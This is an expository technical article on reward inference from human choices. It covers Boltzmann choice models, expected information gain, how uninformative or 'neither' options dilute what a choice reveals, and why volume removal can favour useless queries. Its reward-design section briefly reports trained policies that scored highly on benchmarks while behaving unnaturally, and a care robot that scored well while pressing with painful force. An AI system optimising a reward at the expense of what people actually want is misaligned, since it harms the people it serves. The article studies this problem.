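# Choice set design and expected information gain in reward inference from human choices

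## How a choice carries information about a reward function

Reward inference uses a person's choices to estimate what they want. It is part of machine learning and robotics, and similar methods were used earlier in statistics and survey design. The estimate takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number for how good the person considers it. A delivery robot's reward function might add points for arriving, subtract a few for every minute on the way, and subtract many more for running over someone's foot. Given such a function, a reinforcement learning algorithm can search by trial and error for behaviour that scores highly.

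How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. Picking tea is evidence of a taste for tea if coffee was also available, but it is evidence of very little if tea was the only option. Choice set design means selecting the options so that the person's answer will be as informative as possible. Expected information gain is the usual measure of how informative the answer will be, calculated before the question is asked.

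### Why researchers infer rewards

Writing down a reward function, instead of inferring it from choices, works for simple games because winning is easy to define, but it works badly for tasks like driving. Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that the designer of a driving reward must trade off distance to other cars, the speed limit, arrival at the destination and many other factors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of how the rewards in eight publications on self-driving were designed. In all eight, the researchers had tuned the reward by trial and error until the resulting behaviour satisfied them.

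*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Five of them could see only the total reward that their weights gave to pairs of example landings. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards hit the landing pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents hit the pad in 63% of attempts. The percentages are imprecise because the groups were small (the standard errors are close to 20 points), but both groups had to adjust the weights many times.

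Language models now write much of this reward code. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), their code typically far outperforms human-written code, but the comparison uses benchmark scores, which are themselves rewards that somebody wrote. On a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A simulated care robot scored well on a benchmark for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Writing rewards faster does not settle where the information about what people want will come from.

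*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer writes it with particular training situations in mind, so it may mislead in new ones. Treated as evidence, the reward can be used alongside other evidence, such as which of two behaviours a person prefers, how they do the task themselves, and when they try to switch the system off.

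### Options and the behaviour they stand for

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these kinds of evidence as approximately rational choices. To interpret a choice, a learner needs the choice set, meaning the options the person could have chosen from, and a grounding, which is a function that maps each option to robot behaviour. That behaviour is usually a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) or a probability distribution over trajectories.

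The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, and many human signals, such as sentences, are not behaviour it can score. The instruction "Do not go into the water" can stand for all the trajectories that stay dry, which the learner can score. A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. The learner can infer this if it considers the other sentences in the person's choice set.

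A choice set is explicit when the person sees the options, as in a comparison, where the robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better. It is implicit when the learner must assume what the options were. In a demonstration, for example, the person performs the task, and the learner treats the performance as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have performed. Implicit sets let the person choose from far more options than could be displayed, but, as Jeon and colleagues note, a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

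In one illustration from the literature, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. Suppose the person favours a path that goes round the rug and ends at the goal. If they chose it over a path that crosses the rug to the same goal, the learner can rule out reward functions on which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrated the path, the alternatives include paths that stop short of the goal and paths that graze the rug's edge. The learner can then also rule out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad or dirtying the rug is good. The favoured path can be the same in both cases, and the additional information comes from the paths the person turned down.

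The off switch shows the same dependence. In the simplest reading, the person can either press it or do nothing. Pressing grounds to whatever the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing grounds to the rest of the robot's planned trajectory, so a press is a comparison between the two. The press is evidence only because the person's decision depends on how good the plan is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with a bolt of lightning, which would also stop the robot but carry no information about anyone's wishes.

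Other interpretations of the button give the person more options. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person can see the planned trajectory and picks the moment to halt it. A press at the fifth step is then also evidence against stopping at the fourth or the sixth. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either switch the robot off or nudge it onto another path in a grid world with lava. In one layout, every available nudge led through lava, and the person switched the robot off. A learner that took the unused nudges into account became more confident than one that ignored them that lava was bad. This advantage disappeared when the person chose at random between nudging and switching off, because a random choice between the two carries no information about either.

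### From a choice to a belief

People make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of how often they pick each option. The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model. For a reward function r and a choice set C, it gives option c the probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(c) is shorthand for the reward of the behaviour to which c grounds (the average reward, if c grounds to several behaviours). The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the person always picks an option with the highest reward. Some authors write the inverse: in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch paper, β = 0 describes a perfectly rational person.

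With two options A and B the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, familiar from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' rewards. Adding ten points to every option changes no probability, so no number of choices can reveal the zero point of a person's reward scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the rationality parameter β, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences from one who makes few mistakes. Researchers usually resolve this second ambiguity by fixing β or the size of the reward weights in advance.

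Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, and the learner knows nothing else about them. The model that assumes least beyond this is the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those with that average reward. Maximising entropy under this constraint gives probabilities proportional to exp(β · r), where β is the multiplier attached to the constraint and is smaller when ε is larger. The derivation supports the model as a default when the learner knows nothing more, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow this distribution.

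The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function it considers possible. After the person chooses c, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

Observing a choice multiplies the odds between any two reward functions by the ratio of the choice's probabilities under them. If this ratio is 1 for every pair, the belief about the reward function does not change.

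The alternatives affect the probability of a choice through the sum in the Boltzmann denominator. Suppose that β = 1 and that there are two candidate reward functions. The first gives +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for stopping short, and the second gives 0 to every path. If the person chooses between two paths that both reach the goal, each path has probability one half under either function, so the choice doesn't help distinguish them. If a third path that stops short is added, each successful path has a probability of about 0.47 under the first function and 0.33 under the second. The same choice as before now multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by about 1.4.

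### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare questions before asking them, the learner needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the standard one. For a belief that gives probability p(r) to each reward function r,

H(R) = −Σ p(r) · log₂ p(r),

measured in bits. A fair coin has one bit, and a certainty has none. In their simulations Ghosal and colleagues approximated the space of rewards by 1,000 points; if all of them are equally likely, the entropy is just under 10 bits.

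A query is a question that fixes the choice set, such as "A or B?". Write Y for the answer, still unknown. The expected information gain of the query is the average fall in entropy about the reward function, with each possible answer weighted by how likely the learner thinks it is:

EIG = H(R) − Σ p(y) · H(R | Y = y).

Call this the belief form, since both its terms measure uncertainty about the reward. An equivalent expression, the answer form, measures uncertainty about what the person will say:

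EIG = H(Y) − Σ p(r) · H(Y | R = r).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the learner's current prediction of the answer. The second term is the average entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the reward function, so it measures how unreliable the person's answers are.

Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, set out the steps that connect the two. In the belief form, H(R) is the average of −log₂ p(r), and the term subtracted from it is the average of −log₂ p(r | y), both taken over reward functions and answers jointly. Their difference is therefore the average of

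log₂ [p(r | y) / p(r)].

By Bayes' rule p(r | y) / p(r) equals p(y | r) / p(y), so the same quantity is the average of

log₂ [p(y | r) / p(y)].

Splitting this logarithm gives H(Y), the average of −log₂ p(y), minus the average of −log₂ p(y | r), which is the second term of the answer form. The common value is the mutual information between answer and reward. It is never negative and is zero only when the answer and reward are independent.

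The answer form is usually much easier to compute. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out that the belief form requires updating the belief for every candidate question and every possible answer, then computing the entropy of each updated belief, which may have many dimensions. The answer form needs only the current belief and the entropies of answers, and an answer to "A or B?" has just two values. A program can draw a few hundred reward functions from the current belief and compute the choice probabilities under each. It then estimates the gain as the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the separate entropies.

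The expected information gain from a choice is the entropy of the choice minus its expected entropy once the reward function is known. The second term cannot be negative, and a choice among K options has an entropy of at most log₂ K bits, so the expected gain is at most log₂ K bits, or one bit for a pair and two for a set of four. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions with certainty therefore takes at least ten pairwise comparisons, even from a person who never errs.

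### A worked example

Suppose the learner considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, option A is worth +1 and option B is worth −1. Under the second, the values are reversed. Let β = 1.

The better option leads by 2 under either reward function, so the person picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the person answers A, the learner's belief in the first reward function rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If the person answers B, the belief falls to 0.12, and the entropy is again 0.53 bits. The belief form therefore gives an expected gain of 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. In the answer form, the learner expects A and B equally often, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If it knew the true reward function, 0.53 bits would remain because the person sometimes makes mistakes, so the expected gain is again 0.47 bits.

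More than half of the possible bit goes to noise. How much survives depends on β:

| β | Probability of picking the better option | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| No mistakes (β → ∞) | 1.00 | 1 |

The expected information gain also depends on the learner's starting belief. If the learner already gives the first reward function a probability of 0.9, the same question at β = 1 yields only 0.19 bits on average, because the learner can mostly predict the answer. An answer of B, which has about a one in five chance, would lower that probability to 0.55 and raise the entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. The definition uses the expected gain because only the average over answers is guaranteed not to increase uncertainty.

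Asking the same question a second time adds information, but less than the first time. If the person's errors are independent, the repeat adds 0.21 bits, because the first answer has already made the second easier to predict.

### Where the measure came from

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) uses Claude Shannon's information theory to compare scientific experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later incorporated the idea into a general theory of Bayesian experimental design, first described in a 1972 review. In that theory, the experimenter controls a design, observes an outcome and learns about an unknown parameter. In reward inference, the design is the query, the outcome is the person's choice and the parameter is the reward function.

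Lindley's measure at first had no justification in decision theory. Huan and colleagues credit José Bernardo with supplying one in 1979. Bernardo treated inference as a decision about which probability distribution to report, and asked how to score the report. If honest reporting must earn the best expected score, and the score may depend only on the probability the report gave to the truth, the score has to be logarithmic. The expected improvement in a logarithmic score is the expected information gain.

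For decades, expected information gain was impractical to compute for most realistic models. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how newer estimation methods changed that, and calls expected information gain the most commonly used criterion in the field and typically the best performing. It also warns that the criterion is only as good as the model behind it. In reward inference, that model includes the assumed choice set and the assumed pattern of human error, so a learner that gets either wrong will misjudge which questions are worth asking.

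Houlsby and colleagues applied the measure to preferences in 2011. They treated "is this item better than that one?" as a classification problem whose input is a pair of items, and used the answer form to choose each new pair. Their model of human error resembled Bradley–Terry but used a curve derived from Gaussian noise instead of the logistic curve. On three preference datasets made by converting numerical prediction problems into pairwise judgements, the method needed fewer answers to learn than random selection did. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues stated the same criterion for any human signal that has a choice set and a grounding, so a robot can use it to decide what kind of feedback to request.

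## How uninformative options reduce what a choice reveals

An uninformative answer is a choice that is equally probable under every reward function the learner still considers, so observing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs. Suppose a diner can order a spicy curry, a mild curry or plain bread, and the learner wants to know whether the diner likes spice. If spice lovers and spice haters order the bread equally often, the learner can't infer anything about spice from that order. If both curries were spicy, ordering bread would be evidence, because spice haters would do it more often than spice lovers. Ghosal and colleagues use "uninformative" slightly more loosely, for choices that leave the belief largely unchanged.

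In the extreme case, every answer is uninformative. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a query whose options are all the same trajectory, so the robot's belief does not change whichever one the person picks. More often, a set mixes informative and uninformative options, and the uninformative ones lower the expected information gain by attracting some of the choices.

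### Splitting a choice into two steps

To work out how much uninformative options reduce what a choice reveals, we can divide the options into groups and treat the choice as two steps, in which the person first chooses a group and then an option within it. This works even if the person doesn't think in that order, because choosing an option also determines the group.

Entropy can be split in the same way. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* requires that if a choice is broken down into two successive choices, any measure of its uncertainty must equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties of those choices. In Shannon's example, three possibilities with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made by tossing a fair coin between the first possibility and the other two (1 bit) and then, half the time, choosing between those two with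 probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits). The weighted sum is 1 + 1/2 × 0.92 = 1.46 bits.

Write G for the group that contains the chosen option Y. Splitting both entropies in the answer form of the expected information gain into a group part and a within-group part, and subtracting, gives

EIG(Y) = EIG(G) + Σ p(g) · EIG(Y within g).

The sum runs over the groups, and p(g) is the probability that the person picks from group g. This is the chain rule for mutual information, which *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) proves in the same way. The gain within a group must use the belief the learner would hold after finding out which group the person picked from, because that may itself be evidence about the reward.

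Now suppose that each group is equally likely under every reward function. Learning the group then teaches nothing, so the first term is zero and the belief used inside each group is the original one. If, in addition, the choice within one of two groups is uninformative, only the other group contributes:

EIG(Y) = π · EIG(Y within the useful group),

where π is the probability of choosing from the useful group. The uninformative options dilute the question. They leave the useful answers exactly as informative as before and make them rarer.

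### What the model of choice contributes

The chain rule holds for any pattern of human choice. The Boltzmann model also lets the learner equate the gain within a group with the gain from a smaller question that offers only that group. Under this model, the probability of option a, given that the choice fell in group U, is exp(β · r(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options in U, because the denominator for the full set cancels. This is also the probability of a when U is the whole menu.

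This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that choice probabilities must follow the Boltzmann formula if there are at least three options, better options are more probable, and the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. Under this formula, removing an option that had probability π multiplies every remaining probability by 1/(1 − π). Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent ought to choose, and notes that independence fails when options are similar.

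The dilution result can reverse if the person instead picks the best option except for a fixed fraction of the time, when they pick at random from the whole set. Reinforcement learning calls this rule ε-greedy, and Pitis gives it as an example of a rule that violates independence. In the two-hypothesis example, A is worth +1 and B −1, or the other way round. If the random fraction is 24%, the person picks the better of the two 88% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.47 bits. Adding ten options that are always worth 0 raises the gain to 0.67 bits, because most of the random picks now land on the neutral options, where the learner can't mistake them for a preference between A and B. With a Boltzmann chooser, the proportion of mistakes among picks of A or B stays the same however many neutral options are added.

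### Neutral options in numbers

For the Boltzmann chooser the calculation takes one line. Under either hypothesis, one of A and B has weight exp(β) and the other exp(−β). Each of M neutral options has weight exp(0) = 1. The probability of choosing A or B is therefore

π = (exp(β) + exp(−β)) / (exp(β) + exp(−β) + M),

which is the same under both hypotheses, so the dilution formula applies exactly. At β = 1 the two informative options have a combined weight of 3.09. With M = 2 the person picks one of them with probability 0.61, and the gain falls from 0.47 to 0.29 bits. With M = 10 the probability is 0.24 and the gain 0.11 bits. A learner would have to ask the question about four times, on average, to get one answer that says anything.

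| β | Gain from A and B alone (bits) | With 2 neutral options | With 10 neutral options | Share of the gain kept with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 67% |

Noise reduces the information gain in two ways. It makes the answers A and B less reliable, which would happen even without neutral options, and it makes people choose the neutral options more often. A very noisy person chooses almost uniformly at random, so two useful options among twelve attract about a sixth of the choices. At β = 3, the better option alone has a weight of 20, twice the combined weight of ten neutral options. With ten neutral options, going from β = 3 to β = 1 roughly halves the gain from an informative answer and cuts the probability of getting one from 0.67 to 0.24, so the total gain falls almost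 sixfold. Adding three neutral options halves the gain at β = 1, but it takes about twenty to do so at β = 3.

The number of neutral options matters so much because the Boltzmann model gives each one its own weight. Jeon and colleagues model a choice between several types of feedback differently. The person first picks a type, with a probability that depends on the average reward of the behaviour it would lead to, and then picks an option within that type. If the neutral options formed one type, with β = 1 at both steps, the person would choose A or B with probability 0.68 whether there were two neutral options or two hundred, and the gain would stay at 0.32 bits. So a learner that faces a large choice set needs some information about whether the person weighs the options one by one or dismisses a class of them together.

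It also matters that the neutral options are worse than the best informative one. If a single option worth +2 under both hypotheses replaces them, the gain is 0.14 bits at β = 1 and only 0.05 at β = 3. A careful person nearly always takes that option, so greater care makes the choice less informative. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out the limiting case of a person who has a strict ranking and never errs. A menu can reveal how such a person orders two options only if it contains them and leaves out everything the person ranks above both. Only a menu of just the two lowest-ranked options can reveal their order.

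### When "neither" is worth adding

An option with a constant reward can still be informative. In the example above, choosing a neutral option revealed nothing because A and B together were equally attractive under both hypotheses. If the hypotheses are instead that A and B are both worth +1 or both worth −1, the person has no reason to prefer one to the other under either hypothesis, so a comparison between them has zero information gain, however carefully the person chooses.

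When "neither" is added, again worth 0, a person with β = 1 picks it with probability 0.16 if A and B are good and 0.58 if they are bad. Choosing "neither" multiplies the odds that A and B are bad by 3.7, and choosing A or B roughly doubles the odds that they are good. The expected gain is 0.14 bits at β = 1 and 0.70 bits at β = 3. All of it comes from the group term in the chain rule, because which of A and B the person picks still gives no information.

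Comparisons alone can't show whether an option is acceptable, because they depend only on differences in reward. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) address this for reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses, by letting the person reject every response and fixing the value of rejection at 0. A response's reward is then the logarithm of its choice probability minus the logarithm of the probability of rejection. Adding a constant to every response's reward would change that difference, so the data now determine the level of the rewards as well as their order. A positive score means that the response is acceptable for its prompt.

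The absolute level of the scores matters when a system generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one, because even that response may be unacceptable. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses returned this way more than doubled as the batch grew from 1 to 32. A version that checked smaller batches against the acceptability threshold, and could return nothing, cut these failures by 70%. A ranking alone gives no basis for returning nothing. The threshold is set at zero for every prompt, but zero stands for a different standard each time, because people tolerate more in a poem than in a factual answer. A learner would therefore make errors if it compared scores across prompts as if "neither" always meant the same thing.

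*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) adds an "about equal" button to comparisons between two trajectories, on the assumption that people cannot perceive a difference in reward below some minimum. Choosing it is evidence that the two rewards are close, but the learner can't infer from it whether both are good or both are bad, since the difference is small either way.

One rejection can also rule out many options. If a person who never errs turns down a menu of six products, they find all six unacceptable. Choosing one reveals much less about the other five, which may or may not be acceptable. According to Kumar's analysis, a single menu with every product and the outside option (taking none of them) identifies the person's favourite, if any is acceptable. Finding every acceptable product takes a separate question for each one, offering only that product and the outside option.

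### Duplicates, dominated options and known features

Suppose the designer of the original example accidentally includes A twice. Which copy the person picks is uninformative, and the second copy makes A more likely to be chosen under both hypotheses. At β = 1, the expected information gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.44 with two copies of A and to 0.22 with ten. Under the Boltzmann model, n copies of an option are equivalent to one option whose reward is higher by ln(n)/β.

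People may not behave this way. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a choice between going left and going right, where the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the right-hand path becomes three similar and equally good paths, the predicted chance of going left drops to 0.25, which the paper considers implausible. If the learner expects the person to choose A over C almost regardless of the hypothesis, extra copies of C push the prediction closer to even and can raise the calculated gain. That increase is real only if copies attract people in proportion to their number, so duplicates are best removed even when the formula makes them look useful.

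An option is dominated if another option in the set is better under every reward function still considered. Dominated options with a fixed reward behave like neutral ones but attract fewer choices, so they reduce the information gain less. At β = 1, ten options worth −2 each reduce the gain from A and B to 0.33 bits, while ten options worth 0 reduce it to 0.11 bits. At β = 3, the options worth −2 barely reduce the gain.

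A dominated option can carry information when it is uncertain how much worse it is. Suppose A is worth +1, and C is worth either 0 or −3. A is better under both hypotheses, but a person at β = 1 picks C by mistake 27% of the time if it is worth 0 and 2% of the time if it is worth −3. The comparison has an expected gain of 0.11 bits, which comes entirely from this difference in error rates. The gain falls to 0.02 bits at β = 3, and to zero for a person who makes no mistakes.

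Fisher information, a measure from classical statistics, leads to a similar conclusion. It describes how precisely an answer pins down parameters near a given estimate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses it to plan binary choices, where it contains the factor p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability of one of the options. The factor is 0.25 when the two options are equally likely and under 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.98. Menus where one option is very likely to be chosen therefore add little information, even when the options differ greatly.

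A question can also be uninformative when its answer is hard to predict. Suppose two routes for a delivery robot differ only in travel time, and the value of a minute to the person is already known. If the faster route is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1. The answer has an entropy of 0.84 bits, but all of that uncertainty is noise, because the odds are the same under every remaining reward function. If we add a third route that differs in a feature whose value is unknown, the first two act as a single option worth 0.31 more than the faster route alone. Such pairs become more common as learning proceeds, because each feature whose value is settled leaves more options that differ only in known ways.

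### When to delete an option

Let π now be the probability that the person picks the option under consideration, averaged over the current belief. The chain rule gives the gain from the set that includes it as

EIG(picked or not) + (1 − π) · EIG(the rest, given that it was not picked).

Deleting the option removes the first term and redirects a fraction π of the answers to the remaining options. If the option is equally probable under every reward function, the first term is zero, and deletion multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − π). Deletion then always increases the gain, provided that the rest of the set is informative and the person's choices follow the Boltzmann model. If the option's probability varies with the reward function, the learner has to compute the gain with and without the option and compare the two.

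Most practical cases are of this second kind. Suppose A and B are each worth +1 or −1 independently, so there are four equally likely reward functions. At β = 1, comparing A with B gains 0.24 bits. Adding "neither" raises the gain only slightly, to 0.26 bits. The choice between A and B now contributes 0.18 bits, and the choice between "neither" and the other two contributes 0.08. At β = 3, adding "neither" doubles the gain from 0.49 bits to 1.00, because a careful person says "neither" mainly when both options are bad.

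The "neither" option is useful at the start of an interview but is better removed once the learner has narrowed the possibilities to exactly one of A and B being good. The learner's belief then matches the original two-hypothesis example, where "neither" only dilutes the information in the choice. Removing it at that point raises the expected information gain at β = 1 from 0.36 bits to 0.47.

Discarding "neither" answers after collecting them is different from never offering that option. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human judgements on language model responses, let people answer that neither response was valid, and that its makers excluded those samples. In the four-hypothesis example at β = 3, the choice between "neither" and the other two answers supplies 0.53 of the 1.00 bits, so a learner that dropped every "neither" would ask the question but lose more than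 half of the information it provides. Rebalancing the data can also distort the learned rewards. Suppose people reject both responses 10% of the time, and an engineer resamples the data so that the three answers are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula, every learned reward falls by about 1.5, and responses that people found acceptable by less than that margin now appear unacceptable.

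## Choosing a pair the person can answer and the learner cannot predict

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, and most pairs yield much less. A pair yields little when the learner could have predicted the answer, or when the two options are so alike that the person picks almost at random. A good selection method has to avoid both kinds of pair, but volume removal, a method popular in robotics, avoids only pairs with predictable answers.

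### How a pair cuts the space of weights

Robotics researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features of the trajectory. Write Φ(ξ) for the feature values of trajectory ξ and ω for the weights:

r(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ).

In Driver, a simple driving simulator, the features measure the car's speed, its heading, its distance from another car and how well it keeps to a lane. The learner can compute these features, so it only has to estimate their four weights, ω. Researchers limit the length of ω to 1 and fix β, which is 1 here.

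The answer to "A or B?" then depends only on the difference between the two feature lists, Ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B):

P(A | ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω · Ψ)).

Suppose there are only two features, speed and clearance, and that A is one unit faster while B leaves two more units of clearance, so Ψ = (1, −2). A person prefers A if they value a unit of speed more than twice as much as a unit of clearance, and B if they value it less than that. If we plot each possible pair of weights as a point, a straight line through the origin separates the people who prefer A from those who prefer B. With three features this boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.

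If the person never errs, their answer eliminates every weight vector on one side of the cut. A noisy answer only makes those vectors less probable, and it has little effect on vectors near the cut, which would make the person nearly indifferent between the options. The direction of Ψ determines where the cut falls, and its length determines how sharp the cut is, because people choose more reliably between options that differ more.

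The learner starts with a belief about ω, which may be uniform or may come from demonstrations, and repeats five steps:

1. It draws sample weight vectors from the belief. After a few answers the belief has no convenient formula, so the program takes a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm).
2. It assembles candidate pairs. *Asking Easy Questions* used 500,000 of them, made from random actions.
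3. It computes the probability of each answer under each sample and combines these into a score for the pair.
4. It shows the person the pair with the highest score.
5. It multiplies the belief by the probability of the person's answer under each ω, and starts again.

With M samples, the score for expected information gain is

EIG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω) · log₂ [ M · P(q | Q, ω) / Σ_ω′ P(q | Q, ω′) ].

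This formula estimates the answer form from samples. The fraction compares an answer's probability under one sample with its average probability over all samples. If every sample gives the same probabilities, each fraction is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the pair's expected information gain is 0. With 100 samples and 500,000 candidate pairs, the program computes 50 million choice probabilities per question, which is a routine calculation.

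### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used the same loop with a different score. The learner asks the question whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. If the person never errs, each question splits the space in two and the answer deletes one side. If the person's answers are noisy, no weights are ruled out completely. The learner multiplies the probability of each ω by the probability of the answer given ω, and the volume removed is the resulting drop in total probability before it is rescaled to 1.

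Let p(q) be the learner's predicted probability of answer q, averaged over its belief. The mass that survives answer q is p(q), so the answer removes 1 − p(q). Averaging over the possible answers gives the score

Σ p(q) · (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)².

Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them. They also tried it with real people.

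*Asking Easy Questions* later proved that a query whose options are all identical maximizes the score. K probabilities that add up to 1 have squares that add up to at least 1/K, so no query can score above 1 − 1/K. If all K options are the same trajectory, the person picks each with probability 1/K, and the query reaches this bound. The learner could therefore get the best possible score by showing the same video twice. Whichever video the person picks, every ω loses half its mass. Rescaling then restores the old belief, so the query's expected information gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

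According to the paper, volume removal still worked because the search usually failed to find the maximum. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser that climbs to the nearest one often stops at a pair that does carry information.

The table scores three pairs using four equally likely samples of ω.

| Pair | Chance of A under each sample | Average | Volume removal | Expected information gain (bits) |
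|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice, even split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Clear choice, uneven split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Identical options | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal uses only the average column, so it gives the best pair here the same score as the useless one, and it ranks the useless one above a pair worth 0.41 bits.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

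Nearly identical options are harder to filter out than identical ones, because someone has to decide how different two options must be. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. The question "Would you prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" divides the range in half, so volume removal favours it, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

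Suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their ideal speed. At β = 1, they pick the better of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s at most 55% of the time, and the expected gain is about 0.007 bits. Offering 2.5 or 7.5 m/s divides the range at the same point but has an expected gain of about 0.74 bits, a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions a score of 0.50.

The paper compares two imaginary queries, Q_A and Q_B. In Q_A, the person is equally likely to pick either option whatever their weights. In Q_B, half of the possible weight vectors make the person almost certain to pick the first option, and the other half make them almost certain to pick the second. The learner can't predict the answer to either query, but only its uncertainty about Q_B comes from not knowing what the person wants. The answer form of expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty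 caused by noise in the person's choices, so Q_A scores 0 bits and Q_B scores nearly 1 bit.

Volume removal scores Q_A and Q_B equally if the program averages the probabilities before squaring them, as its sampled formula does. The printed proof squares them before averaging. Identical options are still optimal under that version, but Q_B gets the lowest possible score, so the two expressions are not interchangeable.

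This does not require a separate bonus for easy questions. In the model, a question is easy when the person's own reward function clearly favours one option, and answers to such questions are also reliable. The model does not account for other sources of difficulty, such as two long videos that differ in a detail that is hard to notice.

### Letting the person answer "About Equal"

Another way to deal with close pairs is the "About Equal" button from *Asking Easy Questions*. If δ is the smallest difference in reward that people can perceive, the probability of picking A over B becomes

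P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A))),

with the same expression for B after swapping the two rewards. The probability that remains goes to the third answer:

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

At δ = 0, "About Equal" has probability zero and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. The experiments used δ = 1, at which the person answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when the options are equally good. If one option is better by 2, the person picks it 73% of the time, picks the worse one 5% of the time and answers "About Equal" 22% of the time. Without the "About Equal" button, they would pick the worse option 12% of the time.

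The extra button therefore has a different effect from the neutral options in the previous section. In the original two-hypothesis example, the answer "About Equal" is uninformative, but offering it raises the expected gain from 0.47 to 0.52 bits because it replaces a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

The button also stops identical options from being optimal under volume removal, but only for some values of the threshold δ. At δ = 1, identical options produce the three answers with probabilities 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, which is close to the even split that would score highest. At δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, each answer has probability one third, so showing the same video twice is optimal again.

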